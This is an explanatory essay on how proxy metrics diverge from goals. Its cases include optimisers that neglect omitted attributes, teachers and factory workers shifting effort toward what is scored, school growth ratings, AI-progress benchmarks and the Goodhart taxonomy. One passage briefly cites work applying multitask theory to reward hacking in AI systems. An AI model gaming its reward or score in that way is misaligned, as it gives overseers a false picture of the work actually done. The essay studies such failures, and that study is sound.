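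This works only if the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise the proxy. A wasteful optimiser could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately.

The optimiser also must not move so far between updates that the proxy stops covering what matters most. Suppose it raises ad revenue and engagement by one unit a week from the starting point in the table. The goal peaks at 20 after four weeks and is back at its starting value of 16 after six, so a designer who first checks at six weeks finds no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser stays within this limit, the goal improves at every step until the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as those in the proxy.

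Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. The designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, holds the others fixed, and then repeats this. In the example, the optimiser could trade diversity for ad revenue until both are at 5, then well-being for engagement. The goal would rise from 16 to 18 and then to 20. However, the assumptions of both remedies must hold.

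Updating is also difficult in practice because the designer has to know the state of the omitted attributes at every review, and designers often omit an attribute because it is hard to measure. The remedy is therefore most useful for quantities that are too expensive to measure every day but not every few months, such as the results of a careful survey, and does little for those that nobody can measure at all.

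### Workers with more than one task

Economists had studied a similar problem in the workplace. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to teach the basic skills that the tests measured.

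Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and thinking skills, which it cannot. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for each unit of basic skills is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value of one more unit of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of thinking skills. d is the number of units of thinking skills lost when the teacher produces one more unit of basic skills. If both kinds of skill are worth 10 per unit and d is 0.4, the best reward is 6. If d is 1, the best reward is zero, and the school should pay a fixed salary. Measurement errors lower the best reward further when teachers dislike risk, because the errors make pay depend partly on luck.

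The result is starker if the worker cares only about the total amount of effort, not how it is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home builder who can put effort into finishing on time, which is easy to check, or into detail, which is not. They assume that a job done without attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to put all effort into speed, so a fixed fee is best.

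Fixed pay works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because they assume that workers enjoy working up to a point, and will divide that effort as the employer asks unless they have a reason to divide it differently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser has no such motivation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI, but the advice to weaken rewards is less obviously useful for a system that has no other reason to do the unmeasured work.

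Employers can also divide the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another worker the rest, and to tie the first worker's pay more closely to performance. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for thinking skills, and link only the first teacher's pay to test scores.

They also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. They argue that franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so strong rewards for sales do not lead them to neglect it. This fits the theory, but franchisees and managers may differ in other ways. A better test is to change the reward and measure the effect on work it does not cover.

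### School accountability in Chicago

In 1996–97 the Chicago Public Schools attached consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades who fell below a minimum standard had to go to summer school, and most of those who failed again had to repeat the year. Schools went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and could eventually lose their staff. Pupils also took a state exam that had no direct consequences for them or their schools.

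Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, used individual pupils' records to compare results after the policy with earlier trends in Chicago and with results in other large Midwestern cities. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, an article for general readers in Education Next, he reports that by 2000 Iowa test scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. The other cities had no comparable rise.

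Jacob found that the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on the state exam. Teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, which did not count under the policy. They placed more pupils in special education and made some repeat a year when the rules did not yet require it.

The improvement also varied within the mathematics test. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Teachers may have concentrated on number concepts and computation because these skills had a lot of weight in the test and seemed easier to teach.

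Chicago is good evidence that gains can be largely limited to what a test covers and that teachers move time away from subjects outside it, but it is much weaker evidence that the omitted skills declined. Scores on the state exam continued to rise, as they had before the policy, and Jacob suggests in Education Next that there may have been no substantial trade-off in skills. The exams are also hard to compare, because the state mathematics exam put more emphasis on problem-solving and pupils may have tried harder on the exam that counted.

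### Piece rates and defects in Chinese factories

A factory experiment measured the omitted quantity more directly. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers at five companies in Fujian, China, who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and accessories for GPS devices. The companies recorded each worker's output but checked no more than 5 per cent of the items, without noting who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret.

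Each session lasted about three days. After a baseline period, half the workers received a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others got only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped, so the researchers could compare each worker with and without the bonus. The bonus was generous, at about 40 per cent of base pay.

Output was 9.4 per cent above the baseline with the letter and 25.6 per cent above it with the bonus. The average defect rate, measured as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made, was 0.012 with the letter and a third higher, 0.016, with the bonus. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues put the increase at 72 per cent. The exact percentage should be treated with some caution, because they used logarithms and about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so they first had to add a tiny number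 to every defect rate.

The trade-off appeared only among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output was 29 per cent higher with the bonus than with the letter, and their defect rate was 97 per cent higher. Workers who already earned piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no significant change in defects. The journal version by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also limits the finding to flat-wage workers. The researchers think the piece-rate workers may already have been close to their limits. If so, their usual pay may have drawn effort away from quality long before the experiment, and comparing work with and without the bonus could not detect that. But Hong and colleagues did not assign the normal pay schemes at random, and the two groups worked in different factories.

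Output still rose after subtracting the defects, so the bonus could have been worthwhile for the companies, depending on its cost and on how much harm a faulty alarm does after it is sold. The experiment confirms that effort moves away from an unmeasured task. It does not show quality falling to its minimum, as happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but a few days of bonuses apply far less optimisation pressure than the model assumes.

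Earlier studies had found small effects or none. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) call the evidence mixed, and describe conditions under which piece rates can raise both quantity and quality compared with a fixed wage. Hong and colleagues suggest that many studies found little because workers knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even if it did not affect their pay. Two of these researchers had run an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off. In another study, a journal paid referees to submit their reports on time. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not change, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

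If this explanation is right, a designer can partly protect a quantity left out of the score by measuring it and telling people that it is measured. This is easier than choosing a weight for it, and the measurement does not have to be accurate enough to determine anyone's pay. But this approach depends on people caring about their reputation or their future with the employer, so it may not work for temporary staff.

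### When leaving something out does no harm

An omitted quantity tends to fall when it depends on the same limited resource as the included ones, such as time, money or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this into their model by giving all the attributes a single constraint. Suppose instead that the squares of ad revenue and engagement can add up to at most 50, and that diversity and well-being have a separate limit of the same kind. Maximising the sum of ad revenue and engagement then brings them to 5 each and has no effect on diversity or well-being.

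In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this is the case where d is zero, and the employer can set the reward as if the unmeasured task did not exist. If d is negative, the tasks help each other. For example, pupils who learn to read fluently may become easier to teach in history, which gives a school reason to reward reading more strongly than it would for reading alone. The danger is greatest in jobs that mix measured and unmeasured tasks that compete with each other. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* gives the example of Australian manufacturing workers, who helped their colleagues less when promotion depended on individual performance.

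Correlations in existing data are a poor guide to whether two quantities compete. Schools with good exam results may also have good music teaching, because both benefit from money and a capable head. Within a single school, an extra hour of exam practice can still mean an hour less music. Similarly, the correlation of 0.9 between business results and reliability in StoreBench does not show that training an agent on business results alone would improve its reliability. Better evidence comes from asking the people involved what they would cut back on to raise the score, or from briefly strengthening the reward and measuring the omitted quantity independently, as the factory researchers did.

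The scored and omitted quantities may also start competing for effort only once workers have none to spare. In the factories, the encouraging letter raised output and had no significant effect on defects once the researchers compared workers with their own earlier results. Those workers apparently had some effort to spare, but the bonus pushed them further and quality suffered. An early trial that finds no harm may therefore have tested only the gains available from spare effort, so the designer should keep measuring the omitted quantity as the pressure increases.

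## Measuring speed of improvement as well as level

Speed of improvement is easy to leave out of a score, because measuring a level takes one measurement and measuring a rate takes at least two. Suppose a language school tries two teaching methods, each on one class, and gives both classes a weekly test marked out of 100. Method A's class now scores 70 and is gaining 2 points a week, while method B's class scores 58 and is gaining 4. Any score that uses only the latest results ranks B below A, although B's class is improving twice as fast.

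Including the gain may not change the order. Say the school gives level 80 per cent of the weight and gain 20 per cent, and counts a gain of 5 points a week as 100. The two gains become 40 and 80, and A still leads:

A: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64.0

B: 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 80 = 62.4

The order flips once gain has more than about 23 per cent of the weight. This threshold depends on the scale chosen for the gain. If the school had counted 10 points a week as 100, the order would flip only above 37.5 per cent.

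The weight is easier to choose if you think of it as how many weeks to look ahead. B is 12 points behind and catches up by 2 points a week, so if the trends hold, the classes will be tied at 82 after six weeks and B will then lead. The 80/20 formula equals 0.8 × (level + 5 × weekly gain), so it ranks the classes by where they would stand in five weeks. With equal weights, the ranking would be for 20 weeks ahead. An employer who needs a translator on Friday should care only about level, while a school that will teach the same pupils all year has reason to look further ahead. But looking further ahead assumes that the trends continue, and B's can't continue for 20 weeks because the class would reach 100 in the eleventh.

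A's class may also have known more when the course began, in which case its higher level is poor evidence for the method.

### School districts that start low and learn fast

Reardon (2018), in *Educational opportunity in early and middle childhood*, used about 300 million state test results from 2009 to 2015 to measure level and speed of improvement separately in 11,315 American school districts. For each district he estimated the average score in third grade, when pupils are about nine, and how fast the average rose from then to eighth grade. One unit on his scale is the average difference in scores between pupils one grade apart.

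The correlation between third-grade scores and later growth was −0.13, so a district's early results barely predict how fast its pupils will progress. Average scores across all grades, which are closer to what parents usually see, have a correlation with growth of only 0.21. The differences in growth are large enough to matter, since over the five years pupils in a district one standard deviation above average in growth gain about two-thirds of a grade more than pupils in the average district.

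A measure based only on third-grade scores would rate Chicago and Milwaukee about the same, even though Chicago's pupils learn faster. Chicago's third-graders score below a second-grade level, but by eighth grade they are near the national average. According to Stanford's Educational Opportunity Project, they learn about as much in five years as the average American pupil learns in six. Milwaukee's third-graders have similar scores to Chicago's but are far behind the national average five years later. In Anne Arundel County, an affluent district in Maryland, third-graders score above a fourth-grade level but then learn 16 per cent more slowly than average, and by eighth grade they are only slightly ahead of the national average.

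The Project compares schools to hospitals, which should be judged by how much their patients improve rather than how healthy they are. Growth does seem closer to what schools contribute. A district's socioeconomic status correlates at 0.68 with its third-grade scores and at 0.32 with its growth. But Reardon warns that growth does not isolate the effect of schools, since families and after-school programmes also affect it. His data don't follow individual pupils, so a district can appear to grow faster if its weaker pupils move away. The scores also come from the tests that states use to hold schools accountable. If teachers prepare pupils more heavily for these tests in the later grades, some of the growth could be the test-specific kind that Jacob found in Chicago in the 1990s.

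### North Carolina's school grades

North Carolina grades its public schools from A to F with the same 80/20 split as the language school. Achievement, mostly the share of test results that meet the state's standard, counts for 80 per cent, and growth, a statistical estimate of pupils' progress since the previous year, counts for 20 per cent. An example school in the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Accountability Framework Background Brief* gets 50 for achievement and 75.2 for growth, for a total of 55, just enough for a C. With a perfect 100 for growth it would get 60, still a C. WHQR's *NHCS makes improvements on school report grades* (2026) reports that Ashley High School went from a C to a B in 2026 even though it missed its growth target.

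Carr (2022), in *Measuring Educational Opportunity in North Carolina Public School Districts*, followed pupils in the state's 115 districts from third grade in 2014 to eighth grade in 2019. He combined third-grade achievement with later growth at several weights and calculated how each version correlated with poverty, measured by the share of pupils who qualified for free or cheaper school lunches:

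| Achievement / growth | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| 80 / 20 | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| 50 / 50 | −0.75 | −0.69 |
| 20 / 80 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Giving growth a 20 per cent weight did not weaken the link with poverty, and even equal weights made little difference. This is largely because achievement varied about twice as much between districts as growth did, so growth had an effective weight of only about 0.3 per cent in the 80/20 reading score. If Carr had given both components the same spread, equal weights would have weakened the reading score's correlation with poverty to about −0.60. The state converts both components to other scales before combining them, so the effective weights in the real grades will be different.

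Growth measures take account of where pupils started, which is a good reason to give them more weight. Carr recommends doing so partly because growth is nearly unrelated to poverty. That is a weaker reason, because a random number would also be unrelated to poverty, and if poor districts did have worse schools, a good measure of schools ought to reflect it.

The formula has not changed, and it was used for the 2025–26 grades, released in September 2026. Only the legislature can change it, because the weights are in state law. A task force of the State Board of Education has been working on a replacement since February. A presentation at the task force's June meeting called the 80/20 split "a key concern" (EdNC, *State Board’s accountability task force discusses recommendations for potential performance indicators*, 2026), but members chose to settle on the indicators before discussing how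 to combine them. They had agreed on the indicators by late September (Vinueza McClellan and Steur, *State Board’s accountability task force reaches consensus on indicators for new model*, 2026). A new system could start in October 2027 at the earliest, but it would need approval from the legislature, which did not pass the Department's previous plan.

State law also uses growth without weighting it, by counting a school with a D or an F as low-performing unless it exceeded its expected growth. A rule like this prevents an average from hiding a high rate of improvement, though it helps only schools with low grades.

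In 2026 Louisiana raised the weight of growth in elementary and middle schools' scores from about 25 per cent to at least 50 per cent. The Lens' *Fewer A's, mostly C's* (2026) lists New Orleans schools' scores under both formulas, and some schools change order. Elan Academy is 14.1 points behind ReNEW Dolores T. Aaron Elementary under the old formula and 2.6 points ahead under the new one. The new weights may not be the only reason, because the state also changed how it measures growth and cut the scale from 150 points to 100.

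Starting in October 2027, Arizona will publish separate letter grades for proficiency and growth next to each school's overall grade, so parents will be able to tell a school like method A from one like method B. However, the Arizona Daily Star's *Why getting an 'A' grade will be harder for Arizona schools* describes growth as the yearly rise in a school's passing rate. This measure compares this year's pupils with last year's, who are partly different children, so a stronger intake can look like better teaching.

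### The Millennium Development Goals

The same disagreement affected which regions counted as failing under the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2015. One target was to cut the death rate of children under five by two-thirds from its 1990 level. According to the UN's final report on the goals, the rate in Latin America and the Caribbean fell from 54 to 17 deaths per 1,000 births, or 69 per cent, which met the target. Sub-Saharan Africa missed the target because its rate fell from 179 to 86, or 52 per cent, even though this was a drop of 93 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 37 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

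The economist William Easterly argued in 2009 that the goals' design was unfair to Africa, partly because of choices like this between proportional and absolute change. But absolute change isn't neutral either, because Latin America started with a rate of 54 and could not have cut it by 93.

In 2013, Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Joshua Greenstein and David Stewart proposed testing instead whether each country had made faster progress after the goals were set than before, because they saw the goals as promises to do more. A country already on course in 2000 could meet a target without speeding up, while one that started far behind could speed up a great deal and still miss it. Africa's record on child deaths looks much better by this standard. According to the UN report, the rate there fell more than five times as fast in 2005–13 as in 1990–95, though a faster decline after 2000 does not prove that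 the goals caused it.

### Fast practice and slow learning

An accurate rate of improvement can also measure the wrong thing. In *Learning Versus Performance* (2015), a review of decades of experiments, the psychologists Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguish what people can do during training from what they retain afterwards. Either can change without the other. In one classic experiment, rats that wandered through a maze without reward seemed to learn nothing, but once there was food at the end, they soon ran it as well as rats that had always found food there.

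In a study published in 2007, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Some students practised one kind of solid at a time, and others practised all four kinds mixed together. During practice, the first group solved 89 per cent of the problems and the mixed group 60 per cent. On a test a week later, the first group solved 20 per cent and the mixed group 63 per cent. Students who practised one kind at a time already knew which formula to use, whereas the mixed group had to choose, as both groups did on the test.

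This was a small experiment on one narrow skill, but choosing the method with the better practice scores would have meant choosing the much worse method. The language school has the same problem if it tests its pupils straight after each lesson. It could test both classes again after a holiday, with no revision, to see how much of B's gain is left.

### Four ways to measure speed

The common measures of speed can disagree about the same data. These are the results for the two classes if their trends continue:

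| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope over five weekly tests | 2 a week | 4 a week |
| Gain from the first test to the fifth | 8 | 16 |
| Time to reach 80 | 5 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| Time to reach 90 | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Average score over the four weeks | 74 | 66 |

The *slope* is the steepness of the straight line that best fits all the results. It works well when there are several measurements and improvement is fairly steady. A *gain score* is the last result minus the first. It is simple to explain and may be the only option when there are just two tests, but it depends entirely on the first and last results, even when there are others in between.

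*Time to reach a target* is useful when a threshold matters in practice, such as a pass mark or a patient's recovery (one large COVID-19 trial switched to time to recovery partway through). The choice of threshold can determine which method wins, as it does here. Some people will not reach the target before the study ends, and leaving them out makes a method look faster than it is. Statisticians therefore keep them in the analysis and record that they had not reached the target by the final day.

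The *area under the curve* adds up performance over the whole period, and dividing it by the length of the period gives an average score. It is useful when each week's performance matters in itself, as with sales or a patient's pain. But it mixes level with speed, so A wins easily over four weeks. B's class overtakes A's on the latest test after six weeks but needs about 13 weeks to catch up on total points. Subtracting each class's starting score from its average gives 4 for A and 8 for B, which comes closer to measuring speed.

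All of these can be unfair to a class that is further along. Learners often improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so A's class may also have gained 4 points a week when its score was 58. Before concluding that B is the faster method, the school should check A's old records and compare the classes at the same level as well as in the same week.

### Noise, ceilings and changes to the test

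Rates need more data than levels. Suppose the school follows one learner from each class through five weekly tests, and luck moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of a slope is then

3 / √((−2)² + (−1)² + 0² + 1² + 2²) = 3 / √10 ≈ 0.95

where the numbers in brackets are the weeks counted from the middle test. The standard error of the difference between two slopes is √2 times as large, or about 1.34. The true difference of 2 points a week is only 1.5 standard errors, so the school could easily miss it. The same ten results are quite enough to compare levels, since the difference of 8 points between the averages is about 4.2 standard errors.

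With ten learners in each class, the difference in slopes rises to about 4.7 standard errors if all learners on the same method have the same true slope. Their true slopes probably vary, however. If the standard deviation of those slopes is 2, the difference falls to about 2.0 standard errors, and the school would need more learners, because testing each one more often would hardly help.

Testing over a longer period helps more than adding tests. Nine tests over eight weeks would reduce the error in one learner's slope from 0.95 to 0.39, while nine tests in the original four weeks would reduce it only to 0.77. Reardon had up to 84 average scores for each district, but his estimates of growth were still less reliable (0.86) than his estimates of third-grade level (0.96), on a scale where 1 means no error.

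Growth ratings can therefore change a lot from year to year, although noise is not the only possible reason. Tennessee rates its school districts from 1 to 5 for growth. Chalkbeat's *MSCS earns lowest state growth score in four years* (2026) reports that the Memphis district dropped to 1 in 2026 after earning a 5 every year since 2021–22, even though its reading scores kept rising. The rating compares a district's progress with that of others in the state, so Memphis pupils could improve and the district could still get a low rating. A member of the board overseeing the district blamed the quality of teaching. District officials gave no explanation, and one year's rating is weak evidence for any, especially as the science ratings improved significantly.

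Ceilings also distort gains. B's class would reach 100 in the eleventh week and its score couldn't rise any further, so a gain measured after that would make A look faster. Regression to the mean inflates the gains of learners who were unlucky on the first test, so low starts and high gains appear to go together. Reardon avoided this by estimating his correlation with a model that separates random error from real differences between districts.

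Changing the test is also a bigger problem for a rate than for a level. In 2026 North Carolina let third-graders who had failed the reading test retake it. The share reading at grade level in Charlotte-Mecklenburg rose by 11 points that year, according to WFAE's *For second straight year, CMS students improve on state tests* (2026). A state official estimated that the retests had changed results by roughly 2 to 4 per cent, so most of the rise probably had other causes. The state also lowered the score that counts as a success on the ACT, a college entrance exam, from 19 to 17. Comparing high schools' levels in 2026 is fair because they all had the new benchmark, but comparing 2026 with 2025 mixes two standards.

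### Scales without a natural unit

To rank levels, the school only needs to know that a higher score means a better learner. To compare gains, it also needs a point to mean the same amount everywhere on the scale. Suppose that every 10 points on the language test doubles the length of the news report a learner can follow, starting from one second at a score of 0. Class A's weekly gain from 70 to 72 points then raises that length from 128 seconds to 147, and class B's gain from 58 to 62 raises it from 56 to 74. Measured in seconds, A improves slightly faster, by 19 a week against 18, although B gains more points. The ranking of levels is the same in points and in seconds, and so is the time each class takes to reach a given standard, which is a good reason to use time to a target when the school doubts that points are evenly spaced.

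Members of North Carolina's task force ran into this problem when they discussed giving schools more points for higher achievement levels. Bass (2026) recounts in *NC accountability task force weighs first changes to school grades* that Alan Duncan, the vice chair of the state board, imagined one school that moves all its pupils from level one to level two and another that moves all of them from three to four. He suspected that the first had done the better job, because the work is so hard. Test data alone can't settle that, because somebody has to decide how much each step is worth.

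Many charts of AI progress can make steady improvement look uneven. Imagine a benchmark with 10 easy problems, 80 of medium difficulty and 10 hard ones, scored by the share that a model solves. If a model family improved at a steady pace, its score would rise slowly to 10 per cent, climb quickly to 90 and then appear to stall, because of the mix of problems the designer chose. Such a benchmark can still show that one model is better than another, or that AI can now do something new, but it is weak evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

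*Pretraining loss* has a better-defined unit. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, before the developer trains it further for particular uses. In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

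A fall of 0.1 in the loss means the same improvement in prediction whether it starts from 0.9 or 0.8, so we can meaningfully say that prediction of this code improved seven times as fast. The models' abilities may not have improved at the same rate. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes the loss as a shared measure for the industry, but acknowledges that it corresponds to no task anyone cares about and misses the large gains from training models to reason step by step. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. OpenAI expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in prediction will bring larger leaps in ability, so the loss curve could flatten while abilities kept improving.

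The older part of the curve supports this caution. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet other kinds of training made models far more capable over that time. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI tested the models on little text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the loss per piece and may be another problem.

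One check is whether several different measures speed up at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four and found that progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML V2, which is a set of machine-learning tasks that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on work under such tight limits, so the acceleration may be real but confined to the skills they were training.

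METR's best-known measure uses a natural unit, time. It estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a person. But a natural unit doesn't make the tasks representative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

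### Gaming the starting point

Scoring people on gains gives them a reason to start low, as in the remedial programmes Campbell had heard about. Suppose the language school calculates the slope from the past five weekly tests, and B's teacher lowers the first score by 5 points, perhaps by giving the pupils too little time. The slope rises from 4 to 5 points a week. B's composite score rises from 62.4 to 66.4, ahead of A's 64.0, although B's current level is still 58.

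Using the average of all five tests as the level would do little to deter the trick. B's teacher would lose 0.8 points on level but still add 4 on gain.

People can also hold back improvement. If each year's result becomes the starting point for the next, a very good year makes it harder to show improvement the year after, so a teacher who expects to stay has a reason to spread the gains out.

The most direct protection against people deliberately scoring low at the start is to take the starting score from records made before anyone knew they would count. If there are no such records, someone with no stake in the result should run the first test. Averaging two or three early tests also helps, because it reduces the effect of both luck and a single deliberately bad result.

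## Four ways a proxy fails and how to tell which one is at work

Averaging several early tests reduces the effect of bad luck, but does little to stop a teacher who can lower all the scores. In general, the right repair for a proxy depends on why the metric diverges from the goal.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, listed four possible reasons in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each one a definition and a simple model:

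- *Regressional*: the highest scores tend to contain the most luck and other error, so anyone who chooses a high score also chooses error.
- *Extremal*: the metric followed the goal in the ordinary range but does not follow it at extreme values.
- *Causal*: somebody raises the metric in a way that does not raise the goal.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims acts on the metric.

The *regulator* is whoever uses the metric. Regressional and extremal failures can happen even if the regulator only chooses among cases that already exist. A causal failure happens when the regulator changes something, and an adversarial failure requires a second party.

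### Regressional: choosing luck along with ability

Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Each score is the applicant's ability plus luck:

M = G + noise

Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 draws from that curve averages about 2.51. Scores are the sum of ability and luck, so their standard deviation is √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, and the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. Ability and luck vary equally, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The new employee's ability therefore averages only about 1.77.

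Hiring on the score was still worthwhile. An applicant picked at random would have had an average ability of 0, and even a perfect test would have found only 2.51. The mistake would be to expect 3.55. With 1,000 applicants, the top score would average 4.58 and the winner's ability 2.29, so a wider search brings a bigger disappointment but also a better employee. (Errors with more extreme values than a bell curve can behave much worse.)

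The sign of luck is that high scores fall when somebody measures again. If the employer gives the winner a second test, the second score will average 1.77, because the luck in the first does not carry over.

One remedy is to multiply the score by the share of the variation in scores that comes from the goal, which is a half here. Better measurement also helps. If the employer averages four tests for each applicant, the winner's ability rises from 1.77 to 2.24 and the gap between score and ability shrinks from 1.77 to 0.56.

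Discounting does not change who wins if all the scores are equally reliable, but it can if they are not. Say one applicant scored 3 on a single test and another averaged 2.5 over four. The best estimate of ability is 1.5 for the first and 2.0 for the second, so the employer should hire the applicant with the lower score. The same reasoning applies to schools. The averages of small schools depend more on luck than those of large ones, so small schools tend to crowd both the top and the bottom of a ranking.

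Some of a proxy's errors are not due to luck. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critical reply to Garrabrant's list, quotes his example that height helps in basketball, but the best player is "only 6′3″", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Measuring the seven-footer again would give the same height, so repeating the measurement would not remove the error.

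Many tests have both kinds of error. Suppose half the variance of the noise in the employer's test comes from luck and half from something lasting, such as a knack for tests. The winner's second score will then average 2.66, which is still 0.89 too high, and no number of retests will remove that error. The employer needs a different kind of measure, such as a trial week at work, to find it.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the pattern held

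An extremal failure can come from a formula that was never quite right. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. Suppose h hours of homework a week raise a pupil's marks by

G = 10h − 0.5h²

but nobody knows this formula. A school has records only of pupils who did up to two hours, and it fits a straight line, M = 9h. Within those records the line is never wrong by more than half a point, so the school has every reason to trust it. Here is what happens if the school sets more homework in order to raise the predicted gain:

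| Hours a week | Predicted gain (M) | Actual gain (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 |
| 20 | 180 | 0 |

The second term in the formula is too small to notice at two hours, but at twenty hours it cancels the whole benefit, without any cheating or luck.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other subtype is a *change in regime*, where the formula is right up to some boundary and a different one applies beyond it. In their simple model, G is M + x up to a threshold and M + y above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a reading near the top of its range can go with far more damage than lower readings would suggest.

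Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. His height had a different cause from that of professional basketball players, so even plentiful data about them would not have predicted how well he could play.

The two subtypes call for different evidence. To guard against model insufficiency, the school can collect data over a wider range, or try a little more homework and check the marks before adding more. A change in regime may not show up in data from below the boundary, so the designer has to ask what produces the extreme values and whether the same thing produces the ordinary ones.

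Regressional failure also makes the gap largest at the top, so a disappointing winner does not prove that the failure is extremal. A plot of the goal against the metric distinguishes the two failures better. The plot is a straight line in the employer's case, because expected ability is half the score at every level. In the homework case, the points follow a line at first and then bend away from it. Measuring again doesn't help in that case, because a pupil with twenty hours of homework will do just as badly the next year.

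Until somebody has measured the extremes, the safest remedy is to stay within the range of the data. A designer can cap the metric so that values beyond that range earn no extra credit, or choose a good option instead of the highest-scoring one.

### Causal: moving the metric without the goal

A high thermometer reading is a fair sign of infection because the two are correlated: infections cause fevers, which raise the reading. Aspirin lowers the reading by reducing the fever, but it doesn't treat the infection.

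Manheim and Garrabrant call this an *intermediary intervention*, because the regulator acts on something between the goal and the metric. In *metric manipulation*, the regulator changes the metric itself, like a teacher who alters the grades. A *shared cause intervention* is less harmful. Marks on two exams may agree partly because some pupils are good at exams in general. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, marks may rise on both exams, but they will agree less than before, and further efforts to raise marks on one exam will be a weaker guide to marks on the other.

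The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the extra beats that follow can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart cannot pump properly. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect that drugs suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The number of extra beats was the metric, and survival was the goal.

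The trial's researchers enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first found patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so for these people the drugs were known to improve the metric. They then gave some of them encainide or flecainide and the others a placebo, at random. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. These are the deaths in the final analysis, for which Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the totals:

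| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

CAST leaves open whether extra beats are themselves dangerous. They may be only a symptom of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do nothing by itself. Or they may be dangerous, and the drugs did some other harm that outweighed the benefit of suppressing them. The drugs must have had some harmful effect, because patients who took them died more often, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism. CAST is therefore strong evidence about using these two drugs to suppress extra beats, but weaker evidence about whether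 extra beats are a good metric. A designer should likewise test the particular action that people will use to raise a score.

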